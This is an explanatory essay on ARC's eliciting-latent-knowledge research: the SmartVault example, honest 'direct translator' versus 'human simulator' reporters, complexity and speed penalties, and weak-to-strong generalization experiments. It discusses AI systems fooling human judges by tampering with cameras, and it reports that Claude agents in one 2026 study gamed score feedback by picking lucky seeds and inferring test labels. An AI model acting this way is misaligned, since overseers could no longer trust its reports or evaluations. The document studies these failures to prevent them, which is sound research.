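# Speed, simplicity and consistency penalties for eliciting latent knowledge, and the counterexamples to them

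## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions truthfully from what it knows, including questions whose answers people cannot check. The knowledge is latent because the model uses it without stating it. For example, a model that forecasts what a camera will record has to work out many things that never appear on camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that researches how to train powerful AI systems safely, gave the problem its present form.

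The obvious way to get an honest model is to ask it questions and train it towards the answers that people mark correct. People can only mark an answer when they know the truth, and on those questions a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as a model that reports what people believe, so both get the same marks. ARC therefore looked for a penalty, a term added to the training objective, that would count against the second model. They tried five kinds and described a case in which each might fail.

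### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a large array of actuators that interact in ways too complicated for a person to manage, so an AI system operates them. The main part of this system is a predictor, a model trained to forecast observations. Given recent camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, the predictor outputs the video that the camera would record. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to forecast their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

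The judges can be fooled because they see only the video. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. The judges see a safe diamond and approve, so training pushes the system towards helping thieves tape photographs to lenses. Even if no thief thinks of it, a search over enough action sequences can find camera tampering, because tampering produces good-looking videos. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) had already described much the same problem in a more general system, one that quietly gathers resources and uses them to create a convincing fiction for the cameras.

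Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that more cameras would help, but they decline to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might defeat any given set of sensors. They also don't want people to end up continually adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

The goal is instead to question the predictor. Suppose a plan swaps the real diamond for a fake, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond. Unless the forecast was luck, the predictor's computation must have taken the swap into account. A judge who could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful "no" could reject the plan without understanding anything else about it.

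So ARC add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. To train it, they let a weak AI whose actions people can follow operate the vault. This AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but only clumsily. People label what happened, and the reporter learns to match their labels. ARC hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will still answer truthfully when a much stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow its actions.

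### Bayes nets

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the predictor works, since that determines what the reporter can use. In its test case, ARC assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network whose nodes are variables (such as "Is the diamond in the room?" or "What is the voltage on this wire?"). An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, these determine the probability of every possible combination of values for all the variables.

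To run such a network forwards, one starts at the top and draws a value for each node in turn. Inference is harder because one must fix the observed nodes and work out the probable values of the rest, which requires finding the hidden circumstances that best explain the observations.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a person thinks that one robbery in ten succeeds, that one successful robber in a hundred fakes the camera feed, and that the feed is otherwise accurate. After a robbery attempt, the person sees a diamond on the video. The probability that the diamond is really there is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 99.9 per cent. Tampering is possible in this person's model, but it is an unlikely explanation of an ordinary-looking video.

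The predictor and the people who label the training data each make inferences in their own network. The predictor's network is probably much bigger and made of different nodes. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the planned actions, infers a joint distribution over everything else, and uses it to predict the second part of the video. The labelers see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the state of the nodes in their own network, and use that state to answer questions.

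### The direct translator and the human simulator

ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which takes the predictor's finished inference and computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. A person might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The reporter would search these points for the diamond and check which of the person's options covers its location. It would then answer questions from the human nodes as a person would.

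Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what these translating functions are, or prove that they exist. Their intuition is that both networks predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to translate between them through that reality. Counterexamples only require cases where the right translation is clear, and they work one out in detail in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world.

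The worrying reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part from the predictor. It feeds these into a copy of the human's network, makes the inference a person would make, and gives that answer. It ignores everything else the predictor worked out. Even if the predictor had put the chance of a faked feed at 98 per cent, the human simulator in the toy case would still start from a normal-looking video and put the chance of safety at 99.9 per cent.

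Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the contrast with a pair of worlds whose videos are identical. With an openly visible theft added, the cases look like this:

| What happens in the vault | Predicted video | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
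| A thief takes it and fakes the feed undetectably | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

The training data contain situations like the top two rows. They cannot contain correctly labelled situations like the bottom row, because the person supplying the labels would be fooled. Both reporters therefore match every label and have the same training loss. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to lower this loss, might find either. If it finds the human simulator, the search procedure will again favour plans that fool people.

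Christiano had been working on this earlier in 2021 under other names. He imagined an AI trained both to do a job, such as making money for its owner, and to answer questions about the world. The "intended policy" answered honestly, and the "instrumental policy" gave whatever answer would score well. He saw two ways for training to end up with the instrumental policy. The labels might contain predictable mistakes, which that policy would copy. Or the AI might already need to predict people for its job, in which case it could reuse that machinery to answer questions, while honest answers would require new machinery for putting its own picture of the world into words. (His proposed remedy, that honest answering should pay for its own complexity, fed into one of ARC's later penalties.)

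He then found a version that needs neither condition, and wrote it in symbols. A person pictures the world as some history *s*, with probability P(*s*), and O(*s*) is what the cameras would show if *s* were the true history. On seeing a video *ω*, the person believes P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*). The AI has its own kind of history *s*′, its own P′ and O′, and there is a map *c* that turns an AI history into the matching human one. For a question *q*, the two policies are:

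- human simulator: Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*))
- direct translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = *ω*)))

The direct translator needs *c*, while the human simulator needs the person's model, P and O. Learning *c* may not be easier, even for an AI that has no other reason to model people. Christiano and colleagues built their analysis on this version, reasoning that if a method only stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could still learn its own model of them.

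### Why better labels did not settle it

Before turning to penalties, ARC tried to enlarge the training set until it included cases that the human simulator gets wrong. One idea was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gives wrong answers in training, but one that checks all hundred flaws answers correctly. Because that reporter still reasons only inside the human network, it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

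One could next try to improve human understanding with AI assistants that run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues make the generous assumption that such assistants could be made honest, but still find the approach insufficient, because gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than science does. In their example, training a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might take much less computation than training a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. They want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the unsafe system would, so they cannot wait for the science to catch up.

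The Alignment Research Center's last attempt used imitative generalization, a proposed method that searches for the information that most helps humans predict well, then has humans use it to label data. This might close the gap between science and gradient descent. But the network that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", and a person who adopted it would predict videos very well without knowing how to answer the question about the diamond. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts the predictor uses to represent the world and those a human uses. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, describes learning to map between the two models of the world as the core difficulty.

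I would not be a fair reading to call these proofs that no dataset could work.

Each counterexample describes a possible situation in which the extra labels run out before the human simulator makes a mistake. Under ARC's rules, that is enough to reject a proposal, even without proof that it would fail.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC runs its research as a game between two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker proposes a test case, saying how the predictor and the humans reason in it. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and look for a contradiction in the breaker's story. The breaker needs a new story if the builder finds one, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

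Attacking a failure story can show that it is impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a failure story of his own in which an AI simulates the world at the level of atoms. The story turned out to be impossible because the computer would have had to simulate itself. He repaired it by supposing a model that was only partly low-level, or just alien to humans, and this brought back the difficulty the original story was meant to show.

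To win, the breaker has to show that the trained model gives a clearly bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues break this into three requirements:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a fair case; someone who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years is not.
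- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of knowledge. Its informal criteria include that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that the model predicts better because of it. These criteria leave room for argument in hard cases, but the human simulator clearly fails to report what the model knows, because it would deny a theft that the predictor had used to forecast the video.

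ARC rejects a strategy if it can describe one plausible way the strategy would fail, even an unlikely one. Astral Codex Ten warns readers that many of the objections will look speculative or nitpicky. ARC is this strict because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. ARC also thinks the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can test an idea on paper against a very simple example instead of building it. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent.

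Many readers will want to object to the Bayes net because real neural networks are messy. They use shortcuts, switch between different kinds of model, and do things nobody has a name for. Christiano and colleagues agree, but reply that a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a worst-case method has to handle it. This argument only works for readers who accept the worst-case standard. For everyone else, they offer the judgement that a messy predictor will probably do something like this inference among much else, and that it would be strange for a method to work on a messy predictor but fail on a clean one. Christiano adds in *My research methodology* that he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated.

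I find no experiment behind that judgement in either work,

 and Christiano and colleagues concede that messiness could change when the trouble starts. A method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might hold up in a realistic model until it had a trillion.

### Adding a penalty

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, something other than their answers has to. A regularizer, or penalty, is a term added to the training loss that favours some solutions over others that answer the training questions equally well. It can depend on the reporter's parameters or on the computation it performs, and there the two reporters do differ. All of ARC's proposals have the same form:

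loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts; ARC's sample code uses 0.1. Write A for a reporter's answer loss and R for its penalty, with subscripts T for the direct translator and S for the human simulator. Training favours the translator when

A_T + λR_T < A_S + λR_S.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors. Then A_T equals A_S, the answer losses cancel, and the translator wins whenever R_T is smaller than R_S, for any positive λ. The whole question becomes which reporter has the lower penalty. (This treats training as if it always finds the reporter with the lowest total, which real training need not do.)

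Predictable errors in the human labels favour the human simulator, which reproduces them and matches the label, while the direct translator gives the true answer and is marked wrong. The translator then wins only if λ(R_S − R_T) is greater than A_T − A_S, so its lower penalty must outweigh the extra loss from these errors. Raising λ does not solve this in general, since a large enough λ would favour a reporter that has a low penalty but answers badly.

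Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described essentially the same problem before ARC, put much more weight on these errors. ARC set them aside because training can produce the human simulator even with perfect labels, and because any penalty that favours the translator on perfect labels will still favour it at some small error rate. To reduce the error rate, ARC suggests that trainers count an answer as wrong only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, use an AI critic to point out where a label might be mistaken, and recheck or discard the few examples that most influence the result. The error rate needed depends on how much data the reporter needs. With 10,000 examples, a rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough, but with a billion, it would have to be around one in a billion.

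## Penalizing complexity

ARC's first penalty increases with a reporter's complexity, meaning the amount of information needed to specify it. The human simulator contains a full copy of the human's network, with every node and every dependence between nodes, as well as a procedure for inference and some way of reading the predicted video out of the predictor. The direct translator can leave most of this out. It has to record where each human concept is located in the predictor's network, but it doesn't need to encode facts such as that thieves like diamonds or that dropped objects fall, because the predictor already accounts for them. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought that the translator might well be simpler.

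Their pseudocode measures complexity by the squared L2 norm, which is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters:

penalty = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²

A parameter set to zero adds nothing to the norm, and large parameters add a lot. The norm is only a rough proxy for information, because in many networks one can double the weights in one layer and halve those in the next, which changes the norm without changing any answer. Christiano and colleagues concede that the norm is probably not the most realistic choice and that a real version would need care over the architecture. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every training step, or early stopping might work as well. They leave the choice open because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of these.

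A more targeted version of this approach trains a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, or even for a single question such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the human simulator still needs the whole human network to answer well. Trainers could build on even one trustworthy answer, for instance by requiring a general reporter to agree with the narrow ones.

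### When the predictor outgrows the human

The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's network, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes, but the translator's complexity can grow. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator must specify which bodies make up a person. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator must also specify which arrangements of molecules make up a body. A predictor that works with atoms or fields adds further steps.

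The numbers in this table are invented. They give the human simulator 1,000 units for the human's network and 100 for inference and for reading the video. The human has 50 concepts, three of which matter to the question about people.

| What the predictor represents | Units to translate one concept | Translator, all 50 concepts | Translator, one question | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 4 | 200 | 12 | 1,100 |
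| Molecules | 12 | 600 | 36 | 1,100 |
| Atoms | 40 | 2,000 | 120 | 1,100 |
| Fields | 150 | 7,500 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Something stranger | 500 | 25,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

With the general translator, the penalty pushes training towards the human simulator once a concept adds more than 22 units of complexity, which happens somewhere between molecules and atoms. With the single-question translator, the threshold is much higher, at about 367 units, but a predictor with strange enough concepts still exceeds it.

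Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physics example is not very realistic, and that it cannot go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. In practice they expect messier mismatches, where the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and we may lack words for them. They add that the insides of existing networks already look complicated enough for translation to be long. This is a judgement of plausibility rather than a measurement, but ARC's rules only require the breaker to give a plausible case.

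### A worked case in the Game of Life

ARC illustrated the comparison with Conway's Game of Life. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in large areas of the grid, never individual cells.

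The predictor has learned the cells and the rules. It keeps a probability distribution over possible histories of the grid. When observations come in, it discards every history inconsistent with them, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to make predictions.

People do the same with their own histories, which contain objects instead of cells:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
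|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Any collision |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active regions, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | Active regions, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active regions, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along rows or columns | Active regions, on 0.1% of steps |

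"Active" and "Stable" are catch-alls for anything people find confusing. D is the pattern that Life players call a glider. A person in this world can correctly answer that a D at location (4, 10) on step 30 will be at (5, 11) on step 34, without any idea that a D consists of cells.

Both reporters answer questions about the probability that some object is at some place at some time. Let *w* be a history of cells, with probability P(*w*) after the predictor's inference, and let *h* be a history of objects. P_H(*h* | obs(*w*)) is the probability a person would give to *h* on seeing the observations that *w* produces. Let match(*w*) be 1 if *w* has the object's cell pattern at the right place and time, and 0 otherwise, and let present(*h*) be 1 if *h* has the object itself there. Then:

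- direct translator: Σ_w P(*w*) × match(*w*)
- human simulator: Σ_w P(*w*) × Σ_h P_H(*h* | obs(*w*)) × present(*h*)

(ARC's printed code for the human's inference starts from the predictor's prior. It evidently should start from the human's prior, which the same code defines; otherwise the "human" would be reasoning about cells.)

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft that ARC's report replaced, has a good example of the two reporters giving different answers. People want a glider to cross the grid undisturbed, so they protect it with thick walls of unchanging cells. An adversary converts part of a wall into a churning region that keeps its cell count constant. The observations still look like a solid wall, so the human simulator reports one, while the direct translator answers from the cells themselves and reports that the wall is gone.

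To compare the two reporters' complexity, Christiano and colleagues assume that the small jobs, such as extracting observations or checking one place on the grid, take little code. This leaves two large items. The translator needs a dictionary from objects to cell patterns, and the simulator needs the human's rules for how objects behave. Now make the objects bigger. A spaceship of ten thousand cells may take a thousand times as much dictionary as one of ten cells, but "moves diagonally" is still the whole of what people know about its motion. The dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells and the rules grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the translator can become the more complex reporter. (This needs patterns with no short description of their own. A huge but regular pattern would take up little space in the dictionary.)

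The translator's computation can also grow faster than the simulator's. To find an object, the translator has to check every cell of its pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator's main work is to check which object histories fit the observations. This work grows more slowly if, as ARC assumes, people who deal with larger objects also see the world more coarsely. The comparison ignores any computation saved by reusing the predictor's inference, which matters for a penalty on computation time. The rules of Life are also very short even when the grid is enormous, which causes a problem for penalizing reporters for working with many predictors.

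The earlier draft measured complexity differently. It assumed that a model must learn the human's picture of the world anyway, because the questions use human terms. The simulator then needs only a few extra lines to run human inference on the predicted observations, while the translator needs the whole dictionary as well. Under that assumption, a complexity penalty favours the simulator even without a giant predictor. ARC's later analysis is more favourable to the translator because it doesn't require the translator to learn the relationships between human concepts. Which analysis is right depends on how much of the human network a reporter needs just to understand the questions, and neither work answers that.

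### Whether the human simulator stays small

The counterexample relies on the human simulator staying the same size. One objection is that it would grow, because "the human" here is a person who has already learned as much as possible from AI assistants. More computation for the predictor also means more for the assistants, so the person knows more and becomes harder to simulate. The Alignment Research Center accepts this picture of the human. Its human simulator is a model of the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another, and so on. It grants that such a simulator could be too complex or too slow to beat the translator, but says that showing this would take a new argument.

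One of the report's authors agreed, in discussion, that the human simulator might grow in both complexity and computation, but had more hope for computation. Trainers can plausibly keep making problems that take more work to solve. It is less clear that they can keep making people's understanding longer to write down, because there may be a limit to the complexity of the best theory people could reach by doing science. The author also thought the assistants would probably share most of their parameters with the predictor, because training large separate assistants would cost too much, and so would add little to what the predictor already contained. The author held neither view strongly. I think the objection weakens the counterexample but doesn't remove it, because the penalty still favors the simulator if the translator grows faster.

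A second dispute concerned whether the translator can outgrow the predictor. Abram Demski, who won one of ARC's prizes for ELK proposals, sorted the problem into levels of difficulty. In the hardest, the correct translation can take arbitrarily much computation. Demski argued that ELK is then intractable, so anyone hoping to solve it must show that this case cannot arise. Christiano replied that "arbitrarily complex" conflated the claim that the translator grows without limit as the predictor grows with the claim that it becomes large compared with the predictor. The first could be true without the second if, for example, the translator always had 0.1 per cent of the predictor's complexity. He reasoned that a predictor knows something, in ARC's sense, only if it uses it to predict better, so a reporter that extracts this knowledge should need no more complexity than the relevant part of the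 predictor, plus something for the human's model.

If Christiano is right, learning a translator alongside a predictor need not be much harder than learning the predictor alone. But the complexity penalty can still favor the human simulator, because it compares the simulator with the translator, not with the predictor. To use invented numbers again, if the predictor had a complexity of a trillion units and the translator a billion, the penalty would still favor a human simulator of a hundred million.

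Demski also proposed a measure of how hard a piece of knowledge is to reach. An agent has L-knowledge of an answer if it can run a program that always gives the correct answer and whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is less than L. A program of length 6 that takes 8 steps scores 6 + log₂ 8 = 9.

Later work in the SERI MATS mentorship programme used this measure to look for an upper limit on the complexity of answering honestly. The method breaks one question into simpler ones until the predictor already holds every answer. Adding up the programs along the way gives a loose limit for that question. There is no such limit for all questions together, since someone can always ask a harder one. The same work also gives a reason to doubt Christiano's bound. A predictor may represent where the diamond is and where the vault's walls are without ever working out whether the diamond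 is inside the vault, and a reporter may need a lot of extra computation to answer such questions. These findings favour ARC's single-question reporters over general ones, but an upper limit on the translator's complexity helps only if the human simulator's complexity is above it.

### Following the predictor as it grows

Several entrants in ARC's 2022 prize contest proposed avoiding the large comparison by training a series of gradually stronger predictors, M₁ to M_N, each with its own reporter, R₁ to R_N. They would penalize the complexity of the change from each reporter to the next, instead of the complexity of the last reporter. For a weak enough predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer, so R₁ has a good chance of being honest. Each later update only has to account for a small change in the predictor, while a switch to human simulation always has at least some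 fixed complexity.

In the units of the earlier table, suppose that each new predictor adds 30 units to the translator. After fifty stages the translator has grown by 1,500 units and would lose a single comparison with a simulator of 1,100 units. But at every stage the choice was between adding 30 units to the translator and adding 1,100 for a simulator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that many machine-learning researchers already have a similar hope, that a system made honest early in training will stay honest because honesty needs only small updates. The proposal dealt with all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, and it won a prize.

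ARC's new counterexample is a predictor whose forecasts change gradually but whose way of thinking changes abruptly. For example, a predictor of the Game of Life might reason about gliders, then also start to simulate cells, at first giving the cell-based forecast only a tiny weight in its average. The translator now needs a second dictionary, for cells, whose length doesn't depend on that weight. If that dictionary adds 2,000 units of complexity and a human simulator adds only 1,100, the penalty favors adding the simulator. The result is a hybrid that translates honestly when the predictor's knowledge is in terms of gliders and simulates a human when it is in terms of cells.

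A defender can reply that a good predictor would connect its two methods of modeling the grid. It might simulate most of the grid with gliders and convert them into cells only where the detail matters, and the reporter could then use that conversion. ARC answers that the hard cases are those where translating between the methods is more complex than either method. In those cases, the predictor may gain more by using the same information to improve its new method until it replaces the old one. This counterexample defeats the proposal only under an extra pessimistic assumption about how predictors develop, so it is weaker than the counterexample to the plain complexity penalty.

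### What training prefers without a special penalty

ARC's arguments concern the reporter with the lowest total loss, but ordinary training may not find that reporter. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran early experiments on which solution training does find. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger student model on those labels, mistakes included. As they note, a student that simply learns to predict its supervisor's labels is the counterpart of the human simulator.

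They scored students by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that perfectly copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling, which is the same large model trained on correct answers, scores 1. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training computation.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins. On 22 language-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. Students trained to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label, raised the median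 recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and largest student.

Students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and a student agrees with it only when it is right, they can agree on at most 70 per cent of examples. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have reproduced some of its errors. In the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, well before they had seen all the data once. Larger students copied errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

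The results changed when Burns and colleagues varied how easy the supervisor's errors were to copy. They trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal features. The supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student then did little better than its supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. When they replaced these errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. These students had a light squared-norm penalty, the same kind of term as in ARC's pseudocode, but it did not stop them from copying the errors that were easy to copy.

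These experiments do not test ARC's case directly, because ARC assume perfect labels, which both reporters fit equally well, whereas here copying the supervisor fits the labels better than telling the truth. The experiments are too easy in another respect. A future model will probably have learned in detail how people think, but a large model is unlikely to have learned the particular mistakes of a small one. Burns and colleagues name this as a major difference.

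In an experiment closer to ARC's set-up, models were trained on correct labels for easy examples only and tested on hard ones. Large models often did well on the language tasks. In chess, fine-tuning on easy puzzles did not improve performance on hard ones, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

Work in 2025 mostly confirmed that students pick up errors and tried to explain which ones. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found significant overfitting to wrong labels. Because discarding those labels can leave worse questions behind, they improved both labels and questions. Some models then recovered the whole performance gap on two mathematics benchmarks. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student does not replicate errors that lie outside its own main representations, however closely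 it fits the training labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and recommends against training it for too long. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the truth even as the amount of data grows.

The 2026 results vary widely. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports reinforcement learning against a weak grader, with the ceiling set by training on an expert model's scores. This recovered 8 per cent of the performance gap for Qwen3-8B and 39 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was learning to write plans for alignment experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a four-billion-parameter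 student on a chat-preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97 per cent.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another leading method improved Claude Sonnet 4.0 by only half a point on a production dataset, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see a score computed from the correct labels. Some exploited this by picking lucky random seeds or working out individual test labels from changes in the score. In ELK, nobody has correct labels for the questions that matter, so the 0.97 result shows that a good training method exists for this task, but not that people could have found it without those labels.

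Recent theory helps to explain why the results vary so much. Earlier accounts gave the student some advantage over its teacher, such as more capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a case that needs none of these, in which teacher and student fit the same class of linear models and the student trains to convergence. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show for a simple linear student that

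student's error = error after training on perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student filters out errors it cannot represent and inherits the rest in full. A model that understands people well can represent human errors, so the example gives little reason to expect it to filter them out.

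Li and Cai also construct two worlds that look identical to anyone without correct labels. A student improves on its supervisor in one world, but the same student does worse in the other. Any method that uses only unlabelled data must misjudge at least one of these worlds at least half the time, even with unlimited data. In their setting, a few correct labels can show which world is the real one, but ELK concerns questions for which people cannot supply correct labels.

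## Penalizing computation time

A reporter with a short program can still take a very long time to run. ARC's next penalty is on running time. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to do inference across the whole human network, because almost anything a person believes about the vault might bear on whether the diamond is there. A direct translator seems to have much less to do, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is and the translator only has to find the right nodes and read them.

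The penalty is the time the reporter takes. With *z* standing for the predictor's inferred state, the pseudocode is:

```
time_penalty(question, z):
    start = current_time()
    answer = reporter(question, z)
    return current_time() - start
```

A penalty on computation time has no effect unless the reporter's parameters control how long it runs, and many networks do the same amount of arithmetic on every input. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice one would calculate the time from the architecture and the input instead of measuring it with a clock, which also provides a gradient for training. One could instead set a hard limit on computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of the arguments about such penalties, lists other options, such as counting the network's activations or rewarding it for giving its answer at an early layer.

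A very large predictor seems to defeat the idea at once. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question might require the translator to look at a great many of them, and even a trivial operation on each adds up. Suppose that the translator reads one node in a thousand, which takes 10¹⁰ steps, and that inference in the human network takes 10⁸. The simulator is then a hundred times faster. (ARC's Game of Life example has the same pattern.)

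### Re-using the predictor's inference

This would be conclusive if the simulator always took 10⁸ steps. But ARC's human simulator makes the best inference it can, and it may need far more time to answer a hard question correctly.

In the earlier example of the operator and the hundred camera flaws, a simulator can check every flaw. Now suppose the operator could combine flaws in 10¹² ways and only one combination fits the evidence. The simulator needs about 5 × 10¹¹ tries on average to find it. The predictor has already identified the attack to forecast the video, so the translator can reuse that work, and its 10¹⁰ steps now make it the faster of the two. If the simulator stops searching early to save time, it gets labels wrong and its answer loss rises.

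ARC thought this advantage might last as predictors get bigger. A bigger predictor takes more computation to read, but it also makes harder inferences, and the translator can use all the results without recomputing them.

### When the training questions are easy

The counterexample is a case in which the simulator never meets a hard enough question. It goes as follows:

- Every training question needs only an easy inference in the human network, so a simulator can answer all of them perfectly in some fixed number of steps.
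- That number depends on the human network and the questions, and it stays the same as the predictor grows.
- The translator has to process more nodes as the predictor grows.
- Once the predictor is large enough, the translator is slower, and it has no advantage in accuracy to make up for this.

The doubtful assumption here is that inference is easy. A person who sees an encrypted message can represent the original text as an unknown in their model of the world, but working out what it says might require trying every key, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. No reporter can do exact inference in a network that contains problems like this, so the simulator's computation time can't be constant across all possible questions.

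The breaker only needs it to be constant for the questions in the training set, though. Hard questions may not help the translator either. If the predictor has not decrypted the message, the translator has nothing to read, and both reporters fail. The possibilities look like this:

| Training question | Human simulator | Direct translator | Which reporter it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there, in an ordinary scene? | Makes a short inference | Reads many nodes | The simulator, if the predictor is large |
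| What does the encrypted message say, if the predictor has not decrypted it? | Cannot find out | Has nothing to read | Neither |
| Did the operator tamper with the camera, using one of 10¹² possible attacks? | Searches for a long time | Reads what the predictor found | The translator |

A dataset that favours translation therefore needs many questions like the last one, with labels that people can vouch for. The questions also have to scale with the predictor's size. If the predictor grows to 10¹⁶ nodes while the questions stay the same, the translator in this example takes 10¹³ steps and the simulator is again faster.

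Christiano and colleagues also require translation to be an efficient way to save time compared with every other change to the simulator. I think this condition is harder to meet.

For example, a reporter could read only the predictor's finding about which flaw the operator used, then imitate human reasoning about everything else. It would skip nearly all of the search but would still treat a faked video as real if the attack relied on physics that no human understands.

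Results on small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, suggest that questions can also be too hard. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies networks that learn whether two points in a graph are connected. A network with L layers can follow paths of up to about 3^L steps, or nine for two layers. When too many training examples exceeded that limit, the networks learned a shortcut that failed on new kinds of graph. Giving more weight to examples within the limit led them to learn the general method instead. An ELK dataset might similarly need problems that require too much computation for the simulator but that the translator can still solve.

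ARC could not rule out that a clever dataset would do all this. It considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones and left the question open. (It also thought that checking answers for consistency might supply the hard problems.)

### Translation as part of the fastest reporter

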